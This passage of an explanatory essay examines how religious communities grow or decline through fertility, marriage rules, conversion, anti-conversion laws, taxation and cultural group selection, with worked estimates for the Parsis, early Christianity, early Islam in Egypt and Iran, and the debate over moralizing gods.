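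People often cite the ruling as the source of the rule on mixed marriages, under which a Parsi man's children count as Parsis and a Parsi woman's do not. DW does so in its report on a petition asking India's Supreme Court to strike it down. Sharafi points out that the case was not about such children. The trustees told the court that the community accepted the children of Parsi fathers and foreign mothers, but only as an old and unpopular exception.

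India's Supreme Court may soon limit what closed religious communities can require. A nine-judge bench has considered how far religious custom must yield to constitutional rights, and The Federal's *Sabarimala case* (2026) lists Parsi women's entry to fire temples after marrying out among the disputes that raised the question. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*, one of the judges hinted at a verdict by 18 December 2026. She was hearing a dispute about the Knanaya Catholics, who allegedly expel members for marrying out, so a closed community can exist even inside a missionary religion.

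India had 114,890 Parsis in 1941 and 57,264 in 2011. Their share of the population fell faster than their numbers, from 0.030 percent in 1941 to 0.007 percent in 2001, because the rest of India was growing. In Mumbai in 2010, Parsis had 210 births and 933 deaths, according to the Free Press Journal's *Parsi Community Facing Demographic Crisis, Poverty And Ageing Population Challenges*. Calcutta had about 1,600 Parsis in the early 1980s and now has 347, according to The Telegraph's *Calcutta’s Parsi population drops to 347, lowest since 1980s*.

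Many Parsis blame the marriage rules for the decline, or hope that relaxing them would stop it. *The potential impact of intermarriage on the population decline of the Parsis* (Shroff and Castro, 2011) tested this with a *cohort-component projection*, which carries each age group forward using birth and death rates. The projection started with Mumbai's 46,557 Parsis in 2001, when about a third of marriages were to outsiders, and assumed no migration. The table shows the projected population for 2051.

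| Children per woman | No mixed children accepted | Only those with a Parsi father (current custom) | All mixed children accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (rate in 2001) | 19,136 | 20,122 | 20,535 |
| 1.78 | 29,036 | 31,756 | 32,911 |
| 2.67 | 41,913 | 47,116 | 49,344 |

Accepting the children of women who marry out would add only about 400 people, because Parsis have so few children. If fertility tripled, the gain would be more than five times as large. Fifty years is also less than two generations, so the effect of changing the rule would have had little time to compound.

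At 0.89 children per woman, Parsis would need more than one lasting convert for every two members in each generation to keep their numbers steady, even if every child stayed in the faith. The projection does not test whether they should admit converts.

Closure can't be the whole reason for the decline, because the Parsis also refused converts in the sixty years before 1941, and their numbers grew by a third over that period. Their fertility changed, falling from 4.4 children per woman in 1881 to below one by 1999. Parsi girls went to school long before most Indian girls did, and Parsi women then began to marry later. Slides from the *MoMA Seminar on Parsis in Modern India* (2026) give 182 children under five per 1,000 Parsi women of childbearing age in 1961, compared with 659 among other women.

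The marriage rule may still reduce births in a way the projection omits. In a community this small, young people have trouble finding a partner, and in a 1999 survey 30 percent of Parsi women never married. Shroff and Castro also mention the cost of housing and the high standard of living Parsis expect before they marry. A larger pool of acceptable partners would help only with the first of these problems.

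The Indian government has tried to raise Parsi births since 2013 through Jiyo Parsi, a programme that pays for fertility treatment and other support. It has assisted 534 births since 2014–15, according to the Free Press Journal's *Jiyo Parsi Scheme Facilitates 534 Births As Centre Steps Up Efforts*. Some of those couples might have had a child without it, but even the full 534 is smaller than the number by which Parsi deaths exceeded births in Mumbai in 2010 alone.

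### The Druze, Yazidis and Samaritans

A closed faith spends nothing on missionaries, and its charities never have to support newcomers who joined for the money. Members marry each other and share relatives, so they have more to lose by cheating or leaving. Refusing converts can also help a group survive under a hostile majority. Many Muslim rulers punished people who left Islam and those who had persuaded them to, so a minority that took no converts gave these rulers one less reason to attack it.

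The Druze, who live mainly in Syria, Lebanon and Israel, separated from Shia Islam in eleventh-century Egypt and closed their faith to converts in 1043. They have long kept their scriptures from outsiders and from most of their own members. They believe that a Druze soul is always reborn as a Druze, which leaves no place for converts.

The Druze have grown without accepting converts. Israel had 14,500 Druze in 1949 and about 150,000 at the end of 2022, according to the Israel Central Bureau of Statistics' *The Druze Population of Israel* (2023). The population doubled about every 22 years, as fast as the Amish, though part of the rise came from adding the Druze of the Golan Heights to the count. Growth has since slowed to 0.8 percent a year. Druze women had 1.69 children each in 2025, compared with 2.76 for Muslim women and 3.08 for Jewish women, according to All Israel News. *A Result without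 a Cause* (2023) notes that Druze fertility fell below replacement without the social changes that usually come first. If fertility stays at 1.69, the number of Israeli Druze will eventually fall by at least 15 percent a generation, with no converts to make up the loss.

The Yazidis, a religious minority of several hundred thousand people centred on northern Iraq, are stricter still. Members must have two Yazidi parents and must marry within their own hereditary caste, of which there are three. In 2014 the Islamic State killed or enslaved thousands of Yazidis as unbelievers. By custom, a Yazidi who had converted or had sexual relations with an outsider could not return, even if they had been forced. Yazidi leaders changed this rule and welcomed back women who had been freed from captivity. In April 2019 their council appeared to accept the women's children by Islamic State fighters too, but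 within days it said that it had not meant them, which left the rule on descent in place. Some mothers had to choose between their children and their community.

Samaritans, who follow their own version of the Torah and live near Nablus and in the Israeli town of Holon, numbered only about 150 in 1917, with too few women for the men to marry. They changed their marriage rule, and since the 1920s Samaritan men have married Jewish women, and more recently some women from other backgrounds, who agree to follow Samaritan law. Women who marry outsiders still lose their place in the community. There are now roughly 900 Samaritans. Most of the growth came from births, but wives from outside made more marriages possible and reduced the risk of inherited disease in a community where cousins had married for centuries.

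### Living on converts

Unlike closed faiths, the Shakers relied entirely on outsiders for new members because they were celibate. The preacher Ann Lee brought this Christian sect from England to America in 1774, and by the mid-nineteenth century it had several thousand members in communal villages. They recruited adults and raised orphans and other people's children, but most of the children left as adults. If a typical recruit joined at 25 and lived to 65, a community of 4,000 needed 100 lasting recruits a year to maintain its size. The Shakers could not recruit enough people once factories and cities offered the young other ways to live. Fewer than a thousand were left by 1900, and only two or three remain today, in Maine.

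Jehovah's Witnesses keep so few of their children that they too depend on recruits. In the year to August 2023, the last in which all active Witnesses reported their hours, they spent about 1.79 billion hours preaching and baptized 269,517 people. That is over 6,600 hours for each baptism, or about 32 years of an average member's preaching. The figure for each outsider is higher, because many of those baptized were members' own children. The average number of active Witnesses rose by only about 110,000 that year, because the other baptisms replaced people who had died or stopped preaching. Preaching may also strengthen members' own commitment, since a teenager who defends her faith on doorsteps every Saturday probably becomes more attached to it, whether or not anyone listens.

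Pentecostals have had far more success. They are Christians who stress direct experience of the Holy Spirit, including healing and speaking in tongues. The Pew Research Center's 2014 survey of Latin America found that 9 percent of adults had been raised Protestant but 19 percent were now Protestant, and about two thirds of Protestants were Pentecostal in some sense. The Catholic share had fallen from 84 percent to 69 percent. Births can't explain such a large change within people's own lifetimes. In Africa, the effects of births and conversion are harder to separate. Women south of the Sahara average more than four children, so a church there can grow quickly without converting anyone, and many Pentecostals came from other churches.

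Pew also asked Latin Americans who had left Catholicism for Protestantism about possible reasons for the change. Of these converts, 81 percent agreed that they wanted a more personal connection with God, 69 percent that they enjoyed the new style of worship, and 58 percent that the new church had reached out to them. These answers don't suggest that most converts had compared the arguments for each church's doctrines, though people may not know why they changed, and wanting to be closer to God can include thinking that a church teaches the truth.

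### Friends, kin and arguments

In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed conversion directly by following a small group of early American believers in the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose movement became the Unification Church. The paper lists seven conditions for conversion. Before meeting the group, people had to feel lasting strain, tend to see problems in religious terms, think of themselves as religious seekers and be at a turning point in life. They then had to form a close bond with a member, have weak ties to outsiders and spend a lot of time with the group. Public lectures and advertisements brought in very few people. Friends and relatives of members joined more readily, while some people who liked the doctrine but had strong ties elsewhere never joined.

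Later research still found that personal bonds mattered in conversion, but dropped many of the other proposed conditions. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips (1980) found that friendship and intensive contact with members mattered in conversion to an American Buddhist movement, but that converts had not needed unusual strain or a history of seeking. Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) reported that Mormon missionaries in one American state converted about one in a thousand of the people they called on without an introduction, but about half of those they met at the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

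That comparison overstates the effect of friendship. Someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is usually interested already, and the friend probably invited her for that reason. People can also resist close contact and warmth. Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain, found that about nine in ten of those who attended its residential workshops did not join.

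Personal ties and argument can also work together. A man who ignores a stranger's pamphlet may listen to his sister for an hour and weigh what she says carefully, but personal ties still determine which arguments he hears and how long he considers them. A view whose holders have many friends could therefore spread faster than a better-supported one, even in a long reflection where nobody lies or uses force. Strict groups are at a disadvantage here because rules that keep members away from outsiders also cut the ties that bring in converts.

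### Laws against leaving and converting

Some governments try to stop people from changing religion. In 2019 the Pew Research Center counted 22 countries with laws against apostasy, or abandoning a religion. In some countries the penalties include death. These laws aim to keep people in the favoured religion. About a dozen Indian states instead restrict conversion by force, fraud or "allurement", a term broad enough to cover free schooling from missionaries. Several of the Indian laws require converts to notify officials in advance but exempt people returning to their earlier religion, so they hinder conversion to Christianity and Islam more than to Hinduism.

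Robert Barro, Jason Hwang and Rachel McCleary found less conversion in countries whose governments restricted it (*Religious Conversion in 40 Countries*, 2010). This comparison can't isolate the effect of the laws, because families and neighbours in those countries also tend to punish people who leave their religion. Some of the difference may also come from converts hiding their conversion.

Anti-conversion laws in India probably have little effect on the size of religious groups, because few people there change religion. In a Pew survey from 2019 and 2020, 0.7 percent of Indian adults had grown up Hindu and left the religion, while 0.8 percent had become Hindu. There is better evidence that the laws do harm. Nilay Saiya and Stuti Manchanda (2020) found more violence against Christians in the states that enforced them, perhaps because the laws encourage vigilantes to treat ordinary worship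 as illegal recruiting. But states with such violence were also more likely to pass the laws, so each may contribute to the other.

An apostasy law can affect what people believe even if it changes nobody's mind. A father who has lost his faith may still take his children to the mosque and hide his doubts from them, and they may grow up as sincere believers.

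## How fast early Christianity and Islam gained converts

Historians of early Christianity and early Islam have to estimate the speed of conversion from letters, tax receipts and family trees before they can argue about its causes. They can't interview converts, as sociologists can today, and nobody at the time counted how many people converted.

### Forty percent a decade

Rodney Stark, who had watched Moon's early followers recruit, worked out a growth curve for Christianity in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40 percent every decade. *The Growth of Christianity* (2006) quotes his resulting figures of 7,530 Christians in the year 100, 217,795 in 200 and 6,299,832 in 300. The same growth rate gives about 34 million in 350. If the empire had 60 million people, about a tenth of them would have been Christians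 in 300 and more than half in 350.

According to *Book Review*, an essay on Stark's book, earlier historians had mostly assumed that a sect could grow so large only through mass conversions, perhaps encouraged by miracles. Stark used arithmetic to show that a steady trickle of converts would have been enough. A congregation of 30 grows by 40 percent a decade if it gains about one person a year. Stark also noted that the Mormons had grown slightly faster than 40 percent a decade for a century.

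That makes the rate possible but isn't evidence that Christianity grew at that rate. Stark derived his figure from his starting number and the common estimate that a tenth of the empire was Christian in 300. In *Christian Number and its Implications* (1998), the historian Keith Hopkins points out that this estimate is also a guess. Most scholars have roughly followed Adolf von Harnack, who suggested in a footnote that Christians rose from 7 to 10 percent of the population between 250 and 312.

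Small changes in the rate make an enormous difference over 26 decades:

| Growth per decade | Christians in 100 | Christians in 200 | Christians in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,800 | 67,000 | 0.9 million |
| 40% | 7,500 | 218,000 | 6.3 million |
| 50% | 11,400 | 657,000 | 37.9 million |

At 50 percent a decade, Christians would have outnumbered the empire's whole population by about 311. The starting number matters much less than the growth rate, because doubling it brings each later total forward by only about 20 years. *What will revival look like?* notes that Stark doubted the thousands of early converts reported in the Acts of the Apostles. But even 10,000 Christians in AD 40 would have needed to grow by 28 percent a decade to reach the same total in 300. *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, a post on the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman's blog, starts with just 20 believers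 soon after Jesus's death. They would have had to grow by 56 percent a decade to reach 6 million in 312. If there had been 40 believers, the rate would have been just under 53 percent.

The estimate of a Christian majority in 350 is less certain than the total for 300 because it depends on the shape of the growth curve. At 40 percent growth a decade, Christians would have made up the entire population by about 367, so growth had to slow at some point. If the ratio of Christians to everyone else had instead grown by 40 percent a decade, as in the contact models that produce an S-shaped curve, Christians would still have made up nearly a tenth of the empire in 300, but only 36 percent in 350.

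Most of this growth had to come from conversion. Hopkins notes that populations before modern medicine seldom grew by more than about 1 percent a year for long. Christians on Stark's curve grew by 3.4 percent a year, so the other 2.4 points required about one convert a year for every 40 members. At 1 percent a year, the first 1,000 Christians would have become only about 13,000 by the year 300. Conversion alone, at 2.4 percent a year and with just enough births to replace the dead, would have produced about 480,000. The two rates together produce 6.3 million, because converts had children and those children made converts of their own.

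### Groups that could meet in a house

Hopkins used Stark's curve, without claiming it was accurate, to work out what else must have been true if it was roughly right. In the year 100 there would have been about 7,000 Christians, or one in every 8,000 people in the empire. Hopkins thinks they belonged to more than 100 groups, most of them in towns of the eastern and central Mediterranean. An average group had fewer than 70 people, perhaps 20 men, 20 women and 30 children.

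If 2 percent of Christian men could read and write fluently, there were only about 42 such men in the world, and most Christian groups would have had none. By about 180 there may have been 100,000 Christians, spread over 200 to 400 of the empire's 2,000 towns, and they still usually met in private houses. The earliest church that archaeologists have found is a converted house from the mid-third century, with a hall for 65 to 75 people.

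Ancient writers made Christians sound far more numerous than modern estimates suggest. Pliny, who governed part of northern Asia Minor, wrote to the emperor in about 112 that Christianity had spread through towns and villages and that temples had stood deserted until he took action. Hopkins suspects that Pliny was dealing with dozens of Christians, not hundreds. A century later, the Christian writer Tertullian claimed that Christians were almost a majority in every city. On Stark's curve, they were then about half a percent of the empire's population.

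Fast growth may also have affected what Christians taught. Hopkins estimates that about 40 percent of the adults in a typical group had joined within the previous ten years. Newcomers could learn a few statements about Jesus much more quickly than the detailed observances of Jewish law, and travelling leaders could check those statements by asking or by letter. Hopkins thinks this helps explain why Christianity, unusually for its time, came to define membership by correct belief.

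### Stark's explanations

Stark's growth rate does not depend on his explanations for it, which have to stand on their own evidence. He gave four main ones.

Stark thought Christianity spread mainly through friends and relatives, as modern studies of new religions had found, and that scattered Jewish communities gave missionaries their first contacts. Hopkins agrees that this is likely. He estimates that the empire had about 3 million Jews. If only one in thirty had joined, they and their descendants would account for every Christian alive in 175, but he doesn't think that many did. Sim (2005), in *How many Jews became Christian*, argues that very few Jews converted in the first century. The evidence for personal networks is largely an analogy with modern America, because ancient sources don't record who introduced whom often enough to test it. Some historians, such as Ramsay MacMullen, give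 miracles and healings a much larger role.

Stark's second explanation is that Christians nursed the sick during two great epidemics, which began in 165 and about 250. They had a duty to do so, and even food and water can save someone too weak to fetch them. Bishop Dionysius of Alexandria wrote that Christians had cared for the dying while pagans threw their own sick into the streets. He was praising his own church, though, and nobody recorded death rates by religion. He also wrote that many of the nurses caught the disease and died.

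The direct effect would have been modest in any case. If an epidemic killed 30 percent of pagans but only 10 percent of Christians, the ratio of Christians to pagans would rise by 29 percent, as much as it rose in seven or eight years on Stark's curve. Epidemics could have mattered more by breaking up pagan families and friendships, leaving some survivors with mostly Christian friends. That is plausible, but there is even less evidence for it.

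Stark also argued that Christians had more children than pagans. He cited Christian leaders' condemnation of abortion and of abandoning newborns, and the emperor Augustus's laws against childlessness, which were prompted by worry about small families. Hopkins objects that Stark too readily treats rules as evidence of behaviour. A bishop's sermon against abandoning infants doesn't show how many of his listeners stopped. The empire's population also probably grew during the first two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of pagan births.

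The last explanation was the position of women. Stark believed that Christian women married later, had more security as widows and outnumbered Christian men, and that many of them converted their husbands. Pagan critics jeered that the religion attracted women, but Hopkins regards this as a stock insult. In 303, officials who searched a church in the North African city of Cirta listed 82 women's tunics and only 16 men's, although the clothes may have been intended for poor widows. Hopkins also calculated that if three quarters of converts had been women, a typical group in the year 100 would have had 27 women and 13 men. He thinks such an imbalance would have caused obvious difficulties and must have faded as more Christians were born into the faith.

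### Christian names and Roman roads

Egypt's dry climate preserved thousands of tax lists, contracts and letters on papyrus, so historians can check Stark's curve against people's names. Egyptian parents traditionally named children after gods such as Isis and Horus, while Christians increasingly chose names from the Bible. Bagnall (1982), in *Religious Conversion and Onomastic Change*, used the names in selected papyri to estimate how many Egyptians were Christian. *Christianization of Egypt* (2009) lists his estimates, five of which appear here beside the share that Stark's curve implies for the whole empire:

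| Year | Stark's curve, whole empire | Bagnall's estimate, Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| 274 | 4% | 2.4% |
| 278 | 5% | 10.5% |
| 313 | 16% | 18% |
| 318 | 19% | 50% |
| 353 | 62% | 78% |

Stark took the similarity between his curve and Bagnall's figures for Egypt as support for the curve. But two series that both rise steeply will usually look alike, and Egypt may not have been typical of the empire. The jump in Bagnall's figures from 18 to 50 percent within five years is also too sudden to be a real change in the population. The documents probably list different kinds of people or people from different places. Bagnall revised his account of the pace in 1987, after one document turned out to have the wrong date.

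In *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?* (2013), Depauw and Clarysse adapted Bagnall's method, applied it to a much larger set of names, and found that Christianity spread more gradually over the fourth century than he had thought. In his reply, *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt* (2014), the historian of religion David Frankfurter accepts this as an improvement but doubts that names can date conversions at all. A mother who named her son after a local saint said to cure fevers might still have made offerings to the Nile.

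The reasons for converting changed in 312, when the emperor Constantine began to favour Christianity. Before then, a convert risked social hostility and occasionally death. Persecution was sporadic for two centuries, but emperors attacked the Church across the empire in the 250s and again after 303. Growth before 312 is therefore good evidence that people found something attractive in Christianity, whether its teachings, its community or its charity. After 312 the Church received money and land, its clergy were exempt from expensive civic duties, and by the 390s emperors had banned pagan sacrifice. Stark's curve is smooth across the whole period, so it can't show how much the emperors' support contributed to growth.

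Names also make it hard to separate conversions before 312 from later ones. An adult on a tax list of 330 had usually been named before 312, when his parents had nothing to gain from the emperor by choosing a Christian name. A man who converted in 325 to please an official might have kept his pagan name for life.

Another check is to look at where Christianity spread. In *Spatial constraints on the diffusion of religious innovations*, Fousek, Kaše and colleagues (2018) combined a model of Roman transport with estimates of city populations. In their "gravity" model, a religion passes more readily between two cities if they are large and easy to travel between. Christianity's spread closely followed this pattern for the first two centuries, and it sped up substantially in the third.

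The result supports the idea that ordinary travellers carried the religion from town to town. It is weak evidence of why anyone accepted it, since a fashion or a disease might have spread along the same roads. The places and dates come from early Christian texts, which Fousek and colleagues consider reliable enough for general patterns. But more texts survive from the third century than from the second, which could exaggerate the later acceleration.

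### The first Muslim name in the family

The historian Richard Bulliet also used names in *Conversion to Islam in the medieval period* (1979), but he took them from family trees. Medieval Muslims compiled biographical dictionaries of religious scholars and other notable people, and many entries list a man's ancestors. A scholar born in Iran in about 920 might have had a father named Muhammad, a grandfather named Ahmad, a great-grandfather named Umar and a great-great-grandfather named Rustam. Rustam is a Persian name and Umar a Muslim one, so the family probably converted around the time of Umar's birth, which was in about 830 if a generation lasted 30 years.

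Bulliet dated many families in this way and added up the conversions over time. The totals formed an S-shaped curve, like those for the adoption of new technologies. According to the Encyclopaedia Iranica's summary of his results, conversion in Iran was gradual and limited until the Umayyad dynasty fell in 750 and then increased rapidly. Bulliet drew similar curves for Iraq, Syria, Egypt, Tunisia and Spain. In Spain, less than a quarter of the eventual converts had converted by the early tenth century, and about 80 percent had by 1100.

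Bulliet's curves show the share of families in his sample that had converted by each date, not the Muslim share of each country's population. Every family in the sample eventually became Muslim, because a family that stayed Christian or Zoroastrian would not have produced a Muslim scholar. Each curve therefore ends at 100 percent, even if a tenth of the country's people never converted. The S shape is also not strong evidence that conversion spread from person to person, because a running total forms an S whenever most conversions fall near the middle of the period, whatever caused them.

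The sample also favours cities, where most scholars lived, and probably families that converted early enough to become prominent. *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* reports that Bulliet concluded in 2005 that his Iranian dates might need to move later by as much as a century to allow for the countryside, and suggests that the same may be true of Iraq. The Spanish curve is based on only 154 genealogies. Errors in the assumed length of a generation also add up over a genealogy. If generations in the imaginary scholar's family lasted 35 years, the estimated conversion date moves from 830 to 815. A family that wanted a grander past could also have left Rustam out.

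### A tax on staying Christian

The economist Mohamed Saleh has tried to measure how much a poll tax motivated Egyptians to convert to Islam. Almost all Egyptians were Christian when Arab armies completed their conquest in the early 640s, and most belonged to the Coptic Church. The new rulers taxed every free adult man who was not a Muslim. Copts could escape this poll tax by converting, but that meant losing their old community. *Identity Taxation* explains that converts had to declare their faith to the authorities, take an Arabic name and become the client of an Arab patron.

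From about 750 the official tax rates were one, two or four dinars a year, depending on wealth. Between then and 969 the tax took roughly 8 to 10 percent of the yearly wages of poor and middling workers, while for the rich it was negligible. Saleh argues that poorer Copts were therefore more likely to convert, which left a smaller and better-off Christian minority. In the censuses of 1848 and 1868, 33 percent of employed Coptic men had white-collar jobs, compared with 14 percent of Muslims. Papyri from before 969 already show a smaller gap. Saleh argues that the gap persisted because scribes and craftsmen trained boys from their own communities.

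Saleh found little sign that births or migration had made Egypt Muslim. About 100,000 Arabs had arrived by 650, when Egypt had nearly 3 million people, and in the nineteenth-century censuses Copts had slightly more children than Muslims. Conversion was almost irreversible, because the penalty for leaving Islam was death and the children of Muslim fathers were Muslims. Saleh estimates that non-Muslims made up 16 percent of the population in 1200, based on the share of villages with a church or monastery. With equal birth rates, Copts would have had to lose only a little over 9 percent of their members in each generation for their share to fall that far, so the tax on non-Muslims didn't have to cause many conversions at once.

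Saleh tested the explanation by comparing districts. In districts where the average poll tax had been higher, villages were 15 percentage points less likely to have a Coptic church or monastery in 1200, and people were 16 points less likely to be Copts in the nineteenth century. The difference in jobs between Copts and Muslims was also wider in these districts. This comparison is better evidence of why people converted than any national conversion curve, because beliefs about God presumably varied less between neighbouring districts than taxes did.

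The evidence is still thin, since tax records survive for only 11 of 76 districts. Local officials may also have set taxes in response to conversions. To get round this second problem, Saleh used each district's distance from the first Egyptian town the Arabs captured, because Arabs tended to settle nearer to it and to enforce the tax more strictly where they settled. But Copts with Arab neighbours also had more Muslim friends, employers and possible patrons, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tax from the effect of knowing Muslims.

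Muslim rulers did not always want converts, because each conversion reduced poll tax revenue. Saleh and Tirole (2021), in *Taxing Identity*, model this as a trade-off between taxing people who want to keep their identity and inducing them to give it up. Around 750, the government began charging converts the same higher land tax as Christians, so that it lost less revenue from each conversion.

Outright coercion may have mattered more in later centuries. Between 1250 and 1517, the poll tax was only about 1.4 percent of ordinary wages, lower than before, yet the share of Egyptian villages with a church or monastery fell from 16 percent in 1200 to 3 percent in 1500. The longest and most violent persecution of the Copts took place in those years, and rioters burned dozens of churches in 1321. The number of Christians probably fell less than the loss of churches suggests. Non-Muslims still made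 up 7 percent of Egyptians in the mid-nineteenth century, and hardly any Muslims could have converted back, so many Copts had probably stayed in villages that had lost their church.

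## Religions that spread because their societies grew or conquered

A religion can gain most of its members through the success of a society that already held it. Egyptian families, for example, each decided whether to become Muslims, but they faced that choice only because an Arab army had defeated a Byzantine one. Biologists and anthropologists study such cases as *cultural group selection*, the spread of customs because the groups that hold them grow, conquer or are imitated more than others.

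### Growth, conquest and imitation

A religion can spread along with a growing population. If a village's customs help it feed its children, its population eventually fills the valley and sends out settlers, who take their religion with them.

Conquest or the collapse of a rival can make a group grow faster, even if the losers survive. The Comanche of the North American plains took captives from other peoples, and within a generation or two the captives' families had become Comanche.

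Groups also copy neighbours who are doing well. In the late nineteenth century, the New Guinea village of Ilahita adopted a men's cult called the Tambaran from the Abelam, a people who were expanding at their neighbours' expense. According to the anthropologist Donald Tuzin, the cult made the village's clans depend on one another to initiate their sons. Villages in the region usually split before they reached about 300 people, but Ilahita grew to well over a thousand.

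Selection between groups requires lasting differences in customs that affect how well the groups do. Migrants would soon blur those differences if they kept their old customs, but they usually adopt local ones, partly because people tend to copy whatever is common and partly because neighbours punish those who don't conform. Selection also requires new settlements to keep the customs of the groups that founded them.

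### When a costly custom can spread

A custom that helps a group may still put the people who follow it at a disadvantage. Suppose two valleys have 100 people each, and some people in each valley share their grain in bad years. Sharers have less for their own children, so the custom becomes less common within each valley. But the valley with more sharers loses fewer people to famine.

| | Valley A | Valley B | Both |
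|---|---|---|---|
| People before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sharers before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| People a generation later | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sharers a generation later | 75% | 15% | 51% |

Sharing became less common in both valleys but more common overall, because the valley where most people share grew. The *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects:

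w̄·Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w·Δp)

Here p is the fraction of a group that follows the custom, w is the group's growth factor, Δ is the change over a generation, and a bar marks the average for the whole population. The overall change equals the effect of some groups growing faster than others plus the average change inside groups, weighted toward faster-growing groups.

Valley A's growth factor is 0.2 above average and its fraction of sharers is 0.3 above average, so their product is 0.06. Valley B is below average by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.06. The covariance is the average of these products, 0.06. Inside the valleys, the changes weighted by growth factor are 1.2 × −0.05 and 0.8 × −0.05, which average −0.05. Adding this to the covariance gives 0.01, the one-point rise in the table.

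The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the growth. If Valley A had grown because of better soil, the covariance would have been just as large, and sharing would still have spread.

The result depends strongly on how different the groups are. Suppose 55 percent of people share in one valley and 45 percent in the other. If growth differs in proportion and sharing again falls by five percentage points in each valley, the overall fraction of sharers falls from 50 to about 45 percent. Researchers measure such differences with F_ST, the fraction of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. F_ST is 36 percent in the table and 1 percent in this example.

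A custom that puts its followers at a disadvantage spreads if its benefit to the group, divided by the disadvantage to the individual, exceeds (1 − F_ST)/F_ST. The benefit is how much a group's growth factor rises if everyone follows the custom instead of no one, and the disadvantage is how far a follower falls behind a neighbour who ignores it. The benefit must be more than 99 times the disadvantage if F_ST is 1 percent, and more than nine times if it is 10 percent. If neighbours punish people who break the custom so severely that following it is no disadvantage on balance, any benefit to the group is enough.

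*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compares cultural differences between neighbouring populations, measured by the World Values Survey, with genetic differences from an older compilation of data. F_ST, the share of total variation that lies between groups, was roughly ten times as large for culture as for genes. This makes selection between large groups much more plausible for customs than for inherited tendencies. However, people in two countries may answer a survey differently because one country is richer, and that difference would fade if their incomes converged.

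A field study of four ethnic groups in Kenya found a similar contrast, with between 10 and 20 percent of cultural variation lying between groups, compared with typically less than 1 percent of genetic variation, according to ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020). People were also willing to cooperate with strangers who shared their norms and beliefs. These findings show that the conditions for selection exist, but the researchers did not observe a case in which a custom spread because its group had won.

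### How fast clans die out in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how fast selection between groups could work. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18 percent of clans died out in each 25-year generation. This usually happened when a clan lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* gives rates for other peoples ranging from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7. Soltis and colleagues inferred from such rates that a custom that helped groups survive would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

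A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that groups with a certain custom never die out, other groups die out at the median rate, and all surviving groups are equally likely to found replacements. The custom then takes about 600 years to spread from 10% of the groups to 90%. If it prevents only half of the extinctions, it takes about 1,150 years. A custom that crossed a region in a century or two must have spread mainly by other means, such as imitation.

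Even these estimates may be too fast for religions. Turchin, who thinks that warfare drove the rise of large states, points out that New Guinea's clans often die out but its language groups rarely do, so the island still has more than a thousand languages. Most of the fighting is between clans of the same people. If one Mae Enga clan replaces another with much the same gods and customs, religion there changes little. Turchin thinks the wars stay small because of the mountains and dense forest. On the open Eurasian steppe, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic peoples replaced one another's languages across thousands of kilometres.

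### Gods who punish cheats

In an influential 2016 paper, the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues applied this theory to religion. In a small band, everyone knows who cheats, but in a city most dealings are between strangers. A trader who believes that a god punishes false weights has a reason to be honest when nobody is looking, and customers who share his belief have a reason to trust him. Demanding displays of faith, such as fasts, help to show that he isn't pretending. Rules that favour marriage and large families increase the number of believers.

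This combination could arise without anyone designing it. Norenzayan and colleagues think that societies came upon its parts at different times, and that societies with more of the parts cooperated better, had more children, and absorbed or impressed their neighbours. In *The Evolution of Prosocial Religions*, Slingerland, Henrich and Norenzayan also treat the beliefs, rituals and institutions of the world religions as a package shaped by competition between groups. Norenzayan grants that religion is not necessary for moral behaviour and that other institutions can widen cooperation too. For example, fear of an inspector gives a trader much the same reason to use honest weights as fear of a god.

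Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, tested whether people who believe in moralizing gods treat distant strangers better. Their 2,228 participants included foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. In one game, a player had 30 coins and two cups, one for a distant person of the same religion and the other for the player or someone local. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and rolled a die with two colours, which determined whether the coin was supposed to go in that cup or the other one. Nobody could catch a cheat, but honest players would put an average of 15 coins in each cup. In a second game, players divided the coins however they liked.

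Players who described their god as more watchful and punishing favoured local people less in the first game and gave more to distant fellow believers in the second. How they treated people of other religions varied by place. Lang and colleagues suggest that belief in such gods may also encourage generosity towards outsiders when the groups are not hostile to each other.

This correlation supports the link between belief and cooperation, but it doesn't show that belief causes cooperation. A scrupulous upbringing might lead someone both to share fairly and to imagine a strict god. The games also can't show that sharing a few coins with distant believers ever helped a society grow.

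### The dispute over which came first

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) reported that moralising gods tended to appear only after a society had passed about a million people. The study used records of 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years from Seshat, a databank in which researchers code features of past societies. If moralising gods had helped societies to become large, people should have believed in them before their societies grew. Rituals that standardised religion across large populations generally came earlier than the gods. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralising gods were not needed to build complex societies, though they may have helped to hold together empires of many peoples.

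Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61 percent of the data points on moralising gods were missing, mostly for societies of under a million people. The 2019 analysis had counted these missing values as evidence that a society had no moralising gods. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known values, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the order reversed and the gods came first.

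Missing records are a serious problem here because large societies are much more likely to have writing. Suppose the people of some region had always believed in a god who punished thieves, but began to write only when their population reached a million. The first evidence of the god would date from just after the society became large. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* gives Hawaii as an example of this problem. Archaeologists know a good deal about early Hawaii, but before Europeans arrived, nobody there wrote down what the gods cared about.

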